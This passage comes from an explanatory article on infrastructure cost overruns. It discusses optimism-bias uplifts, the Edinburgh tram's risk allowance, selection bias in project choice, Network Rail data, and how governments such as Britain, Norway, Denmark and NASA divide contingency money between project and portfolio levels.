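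By 2006 they had dropped the uplift completely. They argued that a P90 risk allowance was large enough to cover listed risks, unlisted risks and optimism. But a simulation's P90 reflects only the risks and probabilities the team put into the model.

The promoters also claimed that their P90 was larger than the provision required by the guidance, which was the expected value of the risks plus a 6% uplift on the risk-adjusted cost. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this using the December 2007 risk assessment for both phases of the tram:

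| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base cost | £528.4 million |
| Expected value of the risks | £38.6 million |
| 6% uplift on the base plus the risks | £34.0 million |
| Total provision under the guidance | £72.6 million |
| Promoters' P90 allowance | £51.6 million |

The promoters' provision was therefore £21 million too small under the guidance. The shortfall looks much larger when the provision is compared with past projects. The 2004 uplift for rail at P90 was 68%, which would have added about £359 million to the same base cost, seven times the promoters' P90 allowance.

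The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million, according to doc.surf's online encyclopaedia entry *Reference class forecasting*. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% in real terms, and the cash figures give the same percentage against the £512 million budget. That budget included the £31.2 million risk allowance, so the final cost was about 61% above the base. The overspend was more than eight times the allowance.

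As with the Niagara tunnel, one overrun can't prove that the P90 was wrong. But on the 2004 figures, nearly 30% of past rail projects had overrun by more than 52%, so the promoters had treated a fairly ordinary outcome as very unlikely.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier concluded that the tram's risk management was typical of British projects at the time, but that its risk assessment had probably increased the optimism instead of reducing it. The simulation attached high confidence to an unrealistic estimate. Independent reviewers had accepted the process without correcting its evidence, although Transport Scotland had called the earlier 12% allowance optimistic. Flyvbjerg helped create the uplifts, so he is not a neutral judge of a project that abandoned them, but the £21 million shortfall can be calculated from the promoters' own figures.

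The official formula would not have kept the project within budget either. It required a provision of less than 14% of the base cost, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier judged its 6% uplift too low to fit the evidence. The case is therefore stronger evidence for checking a risk assessment against past projects than for adding a small standard uplift to the assessment's result.

The promoters had made their own comparison with seven other light rail schemes and found no overrun above 25%. But they measured those overruns from the construction cost at contract award, while the 2004 rail uplifts were based on overruns measured from the decision to build. By contract award, an estimate may already include cost increases that the earlier one missed. The dispute over why projects overrun also centres on the choice of starting point.

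### Optimism and deliberate understatement

Flyvbjerg attributes the usual overrun to honest optimism and deliberate understatement. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) explains why a contingency often fails to correct honest optimism. Planners start with a detailed plan and add something for the unexpected. The plan anchors their estimate, as existing figures do in a risk workshop, so they add too little. In one experiment, researchers gave experienced estate agents different asking prices for the same house, up to 11% above or below the real one. The prices affected the agents' valuations, but the agents insisted they had ignored them.

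If anchoring is the main cause, data from past projects should help, because they give the team a starting point outside its own plan. A second workshop with the same people and plan probably won't help.

Deliberate understatement comes instead from incentives. A city competing for national money gains from a low estimate, and a consultant who wants more work from the city has little reason to object. The Sydney Opera House had an initial budget of A$7 million, set to win approval before an election, and cost A$102 million. The architect's son later said that the published budget was one-eighth of the real one. If so, the building cost a little under twice its real budget, and most of the 1,400% overrun came from understating the budget for political reasons.

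Better data alone will not correct an estimate that the promoter already knows is too low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend greater transparency and incentives that reward accuracy. An uplift alone is not enough, because it raises honest and dishonest estimates by the same percentage. If one city honestly estimates a tram at £500 million and another understates the same tram at £400 million, a 40% uplift gives £700 million and £560 million, so the second city's tram still looks £140 million cheaper.

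### Changing scope and the choice of starting date

The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, and their colleagues, put less weight on psychology and politics. In Eliasson's summary, they argue that clients deliberately change projects during planning and design, so it isn't surprising that the final cost differs from an early estimate. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes Love as more concerned with a project's scope and content, and with how strategic decisions affect an organisation's risk management. According to Love, some causes of overruns lie dormant in a project for a long time before anyone notices them.

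Suppose a government approves a road at £100 million. It then adds a junction for £15 million, and the designers find that the estimate left out £5 million of drainage. The contract budget is therefore £120 million, and the road ends up costing £123 million. The overrun is 23% measured against the approved budget but only 2.5% measured against the contract budget. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would object to calling the whole 23% an estimating error, since £15 million of it paid for a junction the government chose to add.

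Flyvbjerg has answered both parts of this argument. *Megaprojects and Risk*, which he wrote with two colleagues, describes a similar objection from the managers of the Great Belt and Øresund links, two large Scandinavian crossings. They wanted to measure overruns from a later budget, set after politicians had approved design changes. The book defends the decision to build as the internationally accepted starting point for measuring overruns. Flyvbjerg also argues that scope changes are a known risk, which planners systematically underestimate.

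Both sides are partly right, and they are partly answering different questions. The government needed to know at approval that roads like this one tend to grow, so the 23% is relevant to its decision. But it is poor evidence of how well the estimators priced the road they were given. A contractor bidding for the final design should use the 2.5% rather than the 23%.

In Eliasson's Swedish figures, the size of the overrun depends heavily on the date from which it is measured. Estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first appearance in a national plan and the point when it was ready to start. The increase was 20% or less for half of the projects, so a minority with very large increases accounted for much of the average. After the go-ahead, costs rose by only a few per cent.

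This appears to support Love, but Eliasson also found that the government very rarely cancelled a project once it had entered the plan, even if the cost rose sharply. If entering the plan was in practice the decision to build, Flyvbjerg's rule would count most of the cost increase during planning as an overrun. Eliasson would prefer that the government investigate more projects than it can afford and cancel the ones that turn out badly. A general uplift would correct the total budget but would not show which early estimates were about to double.

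### How choosing projects creates overruns

Even if every estimator is honest and unbiased, overruns can appear when governments use the estimates to choose which projects to build. A project whose estimate is too low looks like good value, so it is more likely to be chosen. Projects whose estimates are too high tend to be rejected, and nobody finds out what they would have cost. Flyvbjerg had argued that honest errors would scatter around zero, but Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that this doesn't follow when projects are selected this way.

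Imagine six possible roads, each of which would really cost £100 million and bring the same benefits. Engineers estimate them at £80 million, £88 million, £96 million, £104 million, £112 million and £120 million. The average estimate is £100 million, so there is no bias. The government builds the roads that look cheapest:

| Roads built | Total estimate | Total final cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
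| All six | £600 million | £600 million | 0% |
| Cheapest three | £264 million | £300 million | 14% |
| Cheapest two | £168 million | £200 million | 19% |
| Cheapest one | £80 million | £100 million | 25% |

The more selective the government is, the larger the average overrun, even though no workshop underestimated its risks on average and nobody lied. Someone studying only the finished roads would find a consistent overrun and might blame the engineers.

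Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated how large the effect could be, using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's national plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated benefits per unit of cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects overran by about 15% on average, rising to about 30% when the standard deviation was 50%. In a further simulation with a standard deviation of 40%, selecting only a tenth of the candidates gave an average overrun of almost 40%.

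These results are as large as many of the overruns in published studies, but they come from assumed errors, so they show only that selection could cause a typical overrun. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deliberate understatement also happens. Selection also explains the Edinburgh tram's P90 poorly, because choosing projects with low estimates does not account for a simulation allowing for so little uncertainty.

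Even if the engineers included every road's risks at the right expected value, making the estimates correct on average across all candidates, the chosen roads would still overrun. An uplift based on finished projects already includes this selection effect. For the three cheapest roads, adding 13.6% to the £264 million estimate gives the correct £300 million.

The uplift can stop working if it changes which roads the government approves. Suppose each road has benefits worth £105 million, and the government builds every road with an estimated cost below that. Four roads pass, with a total estimate of £368 million and a final cost of £400 million, so the overrun is 8.7%. If the government adds 8.7% to the next six estimates and keeps the same test, the £104 million road becomes £113 million and fails. Only three roads now pass, and they cost £300 million against a total forecast of £287 million,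 an overrun of 4.5% even after the uplift. The rejected road would have been worth £5 million more than it cost.

Eliasson and Fosgerau proved more generally that a stricter test makes the selection bias larger. They also showed that choosing projects by estimated value is still better on average than choosing at random, so the overrun is no reason to ignore cost estimates.

Another remedy is to estimate the chosen projects again. If a new team priced the three roads that had looked cheapest without seeing the first figures, its estimates would again scatter around £100 million. The average overrun would then disappear, unless the government selected again using the new estimates. But a team that starts from the old estimate will probably carry over part of its error. More ground surveys and fuller designs would also help by making the original errors smaller.

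### Whether estimators would lower the base

All these corrections depend on estimators working as they did before. A promoter who expects an uplift has a reason to submit a lower base estimate. To keep a road's total at £100 million after a 23% uplift, the promoter would have to cut the base estimate from £100 million to £81.3 million. A reviewer who compares the prices with earlier estimates should notice a cut of almost 19%, but could easily miss one of 5%.

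Estimators can make this change honestly. Suppose they used to include an informal £5 million margin in a £105 million base estimate for a road, and such roads cost £126 million, an overrun of 20%. Once they know that someone else will add 20%, they may reasonably remove the margin. The new forecast is £100 million × 1.20, or £120 million, which is £6 million too low. When these roads are finished, their overrun will be 26% of the new base estimate, and an updated uplift will correct the forecast. If the estimators cut the base again after each update, the uplift will always be out of date.

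The evidence does not suggest that estimators have cancelled out the British uplifts by lowering their base estimates. Eliasson cites a 2021 study by Park, which found that cost overruns fell after Britain introduced reference class forecasting. If base estimates had fallen by as much as the uplifts added, overruns should not have fallen. The median overrun in the data used to set the British road uplifts was also similar in the 2004 and 2020 studies, at 15% and 18%. But the two studies used different samples and baselines, and many of the later projects were planned before the uplifts existed, so a modest reduction in base estimates could have gone undetected.

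Incentives also vary between organisations. Eliasson argues that the Swedish Transport Administration gains little from understating its costs, because the government sets its total budget separately from the estimates for individual projects. A city competing for a national grant has much more to gain.

The promoters of the Edinburgh tram and HS2 argued for a smaller uplift, which was easier than lowering the base estimate. The Edinburgh promoters' choice of project class alone lowered the starting uplift by 22 percentage points.

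## Who should hold the money, and at what level of confidence

A client can expect a road with a £100 million base estimate to cost £123 million but give the project manager only £100 million. Someone more senior holds the other £23 million and decides whether to release it. British rules tend to favour this arrangement, partly because officials fear that a project team will spend whatever it receives. But a team with too little money may stop work, cut the scope or ask for more.

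### Whether teams spend what they receive

Even an honest manager with £10 million to spare has less reason to contest a contractor's claim or turn down a more expensive station roof. The Infrastructure Risk Group thought that better control of the money committed through standard uplifts could be worth billions of pounds, though it wrote only that uplifts "may be increasing the cost of projects".

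The group also found that taking money back can discourage managers from preventing risks. Suppose a manager prevents a £2 million risk halfway through construction and has to return the £2 million. Her remaining contingency is smaller, so the next unexpected cost is more likely to exceed it and damage her career. She is therefore safer leaving the risk alone and keeping the money.

*Optimism Bias Study* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2015) compared estimated and final costs for 2,050 Network Rail projects from 2009 onwards. About three quarters were renewals of existing track and equipment, and the rest were enhancements such as better stations. Most were small, with a median final cost of £509,000, but the largest cost £254 million.

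Network Rail's budgets used an "anticipated final cost", which included an allowance for risk. Its guidelines added 60% to the most likely cost at the first planning stage and 40% at the second. From the third stage, the anticipated final cost was the mean of a risk simulation. If the 60% allowance was more than most projects needed and teams spent it anyway, many final costs should sit exactly on the budget figure. Many did:

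| Final cost against the first-stage figure | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Below | 52% |
| Exactly equal | 26% |
| Above | 22% |

De Reyck and colleagues suspected that some of the 26% had spent money unnecessarily, but they also suggested that teams might have cut scope when they reached the budget. Alternatively, someone may have copied one figure into both fields of the database, which contained many data-entry errors.

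The 52% of projects that cost less than their allowance permitted matter as much as the 26%, because they show that teams do not always use up what they have. Half of the Hong Kong roads also finished below their early budgets. The evidence supports some caution about handing out large contingencies, but it is too weak to show that teams usually waste them.

### What the railway study recommended

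The study's main purpose was to update the uplifts for British rail. De Reyck and colleagues recommended these, which the Department for Transport planned to adopt in 2016:

| Planning stage | Renewals | Enhancements | Apply the uplift to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: defining the need, feasibility | 66% | 60% | Most likely cost |
| 3: choosing an option | 18% | 17% | Mean from the risk assessment |
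| 4: developing the option | 13% | 0% | Mean from the risk assessment |
| 5: detailed design | 3% | 8% | Mean from the risk assessment |

Combining the two types gives 64%, 18%, 9% and 4%, the percentages in the Scottish rail rules. The last three are overruns beyond what the risk assessments had allowed for. De Reyck and colleagues blamed these overruns on overly narrow ranges, and thought better assessments could eventually replace the later uplifts.

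The first-stage uplift of about 65% combines Network Rail's allowance with the overrun that remained. The allowance added 60% to the most likely cost to give the anticipated final cost, and final costs averaged 3% above that, so the full uplift is 1.60 × 1.03 − 1. The Department for Transport warned that such percentages do not show how far Network Rail had underforecast its costs. Across all five stages, costs exceeded the forecasts that included allowances by only 7%.

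The figures for individual stages are less certain than you'd expect from the number of projects. Network Rail hadn't recorded its allowances separately, so De Reyck and colleagues had to assume that teams followed the guidelines on average. For 1,685 of the projects they had an estimate from only one stage, so changes between stages partly reflect differences between the projects. That may be why the enhancement uplift rises from 0% to 8% as the design becomes more detailed. They also removed projects that overran by more than 500% or came in at less than half their estimate, because they suspected errors or major scope changes, but in their later review of the 2020 uplifts they criticised other consultants for trimming extreme results.

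Complexity predicted which projects would need extra money better than size did. Projects that Network Rail ran with a consortium cost an average of 12% more than their anticipated final cost, while the others finished on target. Large projects appeared to overrun less than small ones, but there were too few of them to set separate uplifts.

De Reyck and colleagues advised officials to use the uplift to test whether a business case would survive higher costs, and to hold any contingency based on it at portfolio level, for a whole group of projects. An average overrun is a better guide to what a portfolio needs than to what a single project needs. At the first stage, the average overrun was 3%, but a few large overruns had pulled it up, and 81% of projects came in below it. Giving each project an extra 3% would leave most with money they didn't need and those with the largest overruns still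 short.

The Infrastructure Risk Group had already given similar advice, which De Reyck and colleagues adopted. The two groups shared a member, Jeremy Harrison, so their agreement is not independent support. The statistical argument for a shared fund is strong, but the study did not compare projects that used one with projects funded separately.

A portfolio fund also needs consistent estimates from every project, or the money will go to the teams that ask most persuasively. *Review of how National Highways and Network Rail manage large renewal projects* (2026), by Britain's road and rail regulator, ORR, found national and regional inconsistencies in how Network Rail estimates costs and manages risk and contingency.

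### Two British rules for the same money

HM Treasury tells officials typically not to give a project its contingency (the remaining uplift plus any risks not prevented), because "government self-insures". A government with thousands of projects can cover overruns from its general reserves, as a large company might pay for repairs to its vans instead of insuring them. The funding organisation can use the contingency figure to estimate how large those reserves may need to be.

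The UK government's *Chapter 29 Finance*, part of its project delivery guidance, has the same rule. The organisation that sponsors the work holds the contingency and sets out in advance how a project can draw on it.

In its May 2024 guidance, the Department for Transport leaves the optimism-bias uplift out of the financial case. The risk assessment sets the contingency. The project could hold the contingency up to the mean, and the portfolio could hold the amount between the mean and the P80.

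Suppose a road project at the outline business case stage has a base estimate of £100 million and a 23% uplift. The team puts the expected value of its risks at £12 million and the P80 at £20 million, and has not prevented any of those risks.

| | HM Treasury | Department for Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Project's budget | £100 million | £112 million |
| Held at a higher level | £35 million | £8 million |
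| Total | £135 million | £120 million |

The Treasury's £35 million is the £23 million uplift plus the £12 million of risks, so it probably counts some risks twice. Without double counting, the total would be about £123 million, which is also the average cost implied by past British roads.

The department's £120 million avoids double counting but is based entirely on the team's own risk assessment. Half of past roads at this stage overran their base estimates by more than 18%. If the new road resembles them, £120 million has little more than a 50% chance of being enough, rather than the 80% estimated in the risk assessment. Officials would have used the past record to decide whether the road was worth building, but not to work out how much money it might need.

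HM Treasury's rule therefore gives a safer total, while the department's gives the manager some money to work with. A client could get both benefits by letting the project hold the £12 million and keeping at least another £11 million above project level, to bring the total up to the average of past roads.

HM Treasury requires all departments to follow its manual, which suggests that the manual's rule should prevail. But the Department for Transport did not address the conflict in its April 2026 list of changes to match the new Green Book. The UK Government's 2026 guidance on business cases doesn't clearly settle it either. It lists optimism bias under the economic case and contingency under the financial case, which fits both rules.

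### What a shared fund saves

A shared fund can be smaller than the separate contingencies it replaces, because some projects will cost less than expected when others cost more. Suppose a client has ten projects, each with a correct forecast of its average cost and a standard deviation of £20 million. If costs follow a bell curve, each project needs a margin of 0.84 × £20 million, or about £16.8 million, above that forecast to reach its P80.

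| Who holds the margin | Money needed |
|---|---|
| Each project holds its own | £168 million |
| One fund, correlation of 0.3 between projects | £102 million |
| One fund, independent projects | £53 million |

The fund also gives more useful protection. If the projects are independent and each holds its own £16.8 million, the chance that all ten stay within budget is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, whereas the shared £53 million has an 80% chance of covering all ten together.

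Projects that share contractors, materials and designers tend to overrun together. A client who assumed their overruns were independent when the correlation was 0.3 would hold about half the money it needed.

Pooling does not reduce bias. If each project's forecast is £15 million too low, the ten projects will cost £150 million more than forecast on average, whoever holds the money. The client needs that £150 million plus the margin, a total of £203 million if the projects are independent or £252 million at a correlation of 0.3.

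Separate contingencies can hide optimism bias. Ten contingencies of £16.8 million total £168 million, which is more than the average combined overrun of £150 million. If the client replaces them with a shared fund of £53 million without correcting the forecasts, the chance of having enough money across the ten independent projects falls from about 61% to 6%. A client should therefore add an uplift for the average overrun before calculating how much pooling will save.

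The saving also depends on projects returning what they don't need. With unbiased forecasts and budgets set at the average, the overruns and underspends on the ten projects cancel out in the long run. But if every team spends its full budget even when the work costs less, only the overruns remain, and they average £8 million per project. The fund would then pay out £80 million on average, and it would have to hold roughly £110 million to have an 80% chance of covering the overruns, more than twice the £53 million.

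One very large project can dominate a fund. Suppose nine projects have standard deviations of £5 million and the tenth has one of £60 million. The large project would need a margin of about £50 million on its own, and a fund for all ten would need £52 million. Pooling removes almost all the cost of protecting the nine small projects but barely reduces the cost of protecting the large one.

### Dividing the money between levels

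In Norway, outside consultants review the cost estimate for a large state project before parliament approves it. Parliament normally authorises spending up to about the P85, sometimes minus the value of possible scope cuts. The agency building the project has a target of about the P50 and needs its ministry's permission to exceed it. For a project with an expected cost of £100 million and a standard deviation of £20 million, the agency would plan on £100 million and the ministry would control another £21 million.

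About four in five of the first 40 projects reviewed in this way finished within parliament's limit. That is slightly below the intended 85%, but with 40 projects the gap could easily be chance. The record is much better than the P90s for the Niagara tunnel and the Edinburgh tram would lead one to expect, and the outside review may be part of the reason. However, parliament sets the limit late in planning, so the result is little evidence of how much estimates had already grown.

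Norway sets its limits one project at a time. A government that set aside cash up to the P85 for each of ten such projects would hold £207 million above their total expected cost. If the projects' costs were independent, £66 million above that total would give an 85% chance of covering all ten. Authorising a project to spend up to its limit is therefore different from setting aside that much cash for it.

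Denmark instead used fixed percentages for transport projects. Under rules introduced in 2006, a project received 10% above its base estimate at final approval, and the transport ministry held another 20%. These percentages are easy to apply and hard for a promoter to manipulate. But if Danish roads overran like British ones, whose median overrun is 18%, more than half of project managers would have to ask the ministry for money. The full 30% would cover the average British road overrun of 20%, but not the 37% needed at P80.

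NASA sets its budgets by the chance of meeting both a cost and a deadline, which it calls the joint cost and schedule confidence level. If 800 of 1,000 simulation runs stay within the budget and 780 finish on time, but only 700 do both, the joint level is 70%, even though the budget alone is a P80. Under a policy introduced in 2009, NASA generally commits to a large project at the 70% level and funds the project itself at no less than 50%. More senior managers control the difference.

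The joint measure is useful because late projects usually cost more, and a team can meet a budget on paper by assuming an unrealistic deadline. The measure still depends on the team's inputs. NASA committed to having its Space Launch System rocket ready by November 2018 with 70% confidence, but the rocket first flew in November 2022. NASA should expect to miss about three such commitments in ten, but a four-year delay suggests the simulated range was too narrow.

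Managers on the London 2012 Olympics could get contingency money quickly. The government's 2007 budget was about £9.3 billion, including £2.7 billion of contingency. The authority building the venues controlled part of the contingency and had to ask the government for the rest. The Infrastructure Risk Group recommended this process as an example of informed and rapid release of funds.

The final public cost was about £8.8 billion, so the government kept roughly £0.5 billion. A large contingency need not be spent in full, but the Games needed most of it. Without the £2.7 billion, the remaining budget of £6.6 billion would have overrun by about a third. The final cost was also more than twice the bid's estimate of about £4 billion. The 2007 budget succeeded largely because the government had first accepted a much higher and more realistic figure.

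### When a project has too little

A delay in releasing money can cost almost as much as the problem itself. Suppose a tunnelling team hits bad ground that will cost £3 million to deal with, and its idle workers and machines cost £400,000 a week. If officials take six weeks to approve the £3 million, the delay adds £2.4 million. Slow approvals also encourage teams to hide contingency in their base estimates, which defeats the purpose of a central fund.

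Annual budgets make this harder because government departments receive money by financial year and need HM Treasury's agreement to move it to the next one. A department may have enough contingency over five years but not enough in the year when three of its tunnelling projects hit bad ground.

A tight budget can also become meaningless. Once a bridge is half built, refusing more money would waste what the client has already spent, so the project manager knows that the client will probably pay. If the estimate is biased, nearly every team will ask. Suppose a project has a base estimate of £100 million but an average cost of £115 million, with a standard deviation of £20 million:

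| Project's own budget | Chance of being enough | Average extra money requested | Average money left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million (base estimate) | 23% | £17.6 million | £2.6 million |
| £115 million (average cost) | 50% | £8.0 million | £8.0 million |
| £132 million (P80) | 80% | £2.2 million | £19.1 million |

The averages include projects where the team requests nothing or has nothing left. If teams hold only the base estimate, more than three quarters have to ask for more money, and the client can't easily tell a badly managed project from an ordinary one. If they hold the P80, few ask, but the team on a typical project has a lot of spare money that it might waste.

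The best budget depends on how costly each problem is. Let *w* be the share of leftover money that a team wastes, and *d* the extra cost that delay causes for each pound it has to request. If these rates are constant and the budget does not otherwise affect the cost, the expected loss is smallest when:

Chance that the project's own budget is enough = d ÷ (d + w)

Shops can use the same reasoning to decide how much stock to order when both unsold goods and empty shelves cost money. If a team wastes 25p of each leftover pound and delay adds 50p to each pound requested, the project should hold its P67. If those rates are reversed, it should hold its P33, and if they are equal, its P50. A client that speeds up its approvals lowers *d* and can safely keep more of the money itself.

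The Network Rail study gives reason to think *w* is above zero, but it can't supply a value, because nobody knows how many of the projects that finished exactly on budget had wasted money. A client could learn more by recording why each team requested or returned money, and how long each request took.

A shared fund can also run out when many projects overrun together. The Department for Transport noted that the 2,050 railway projects did not include those in Network Rail's next investment programme, which began in 2014. That programme included the electrification of the Great Western main line, whose expected cost rose by about £1.2 billion in the two years to 2016, to £2.8 billion. Other electrification schemes also became more expensive. The government postponed several sections of the Great Western work, including the lines to Oxford and the centre of Bristol.
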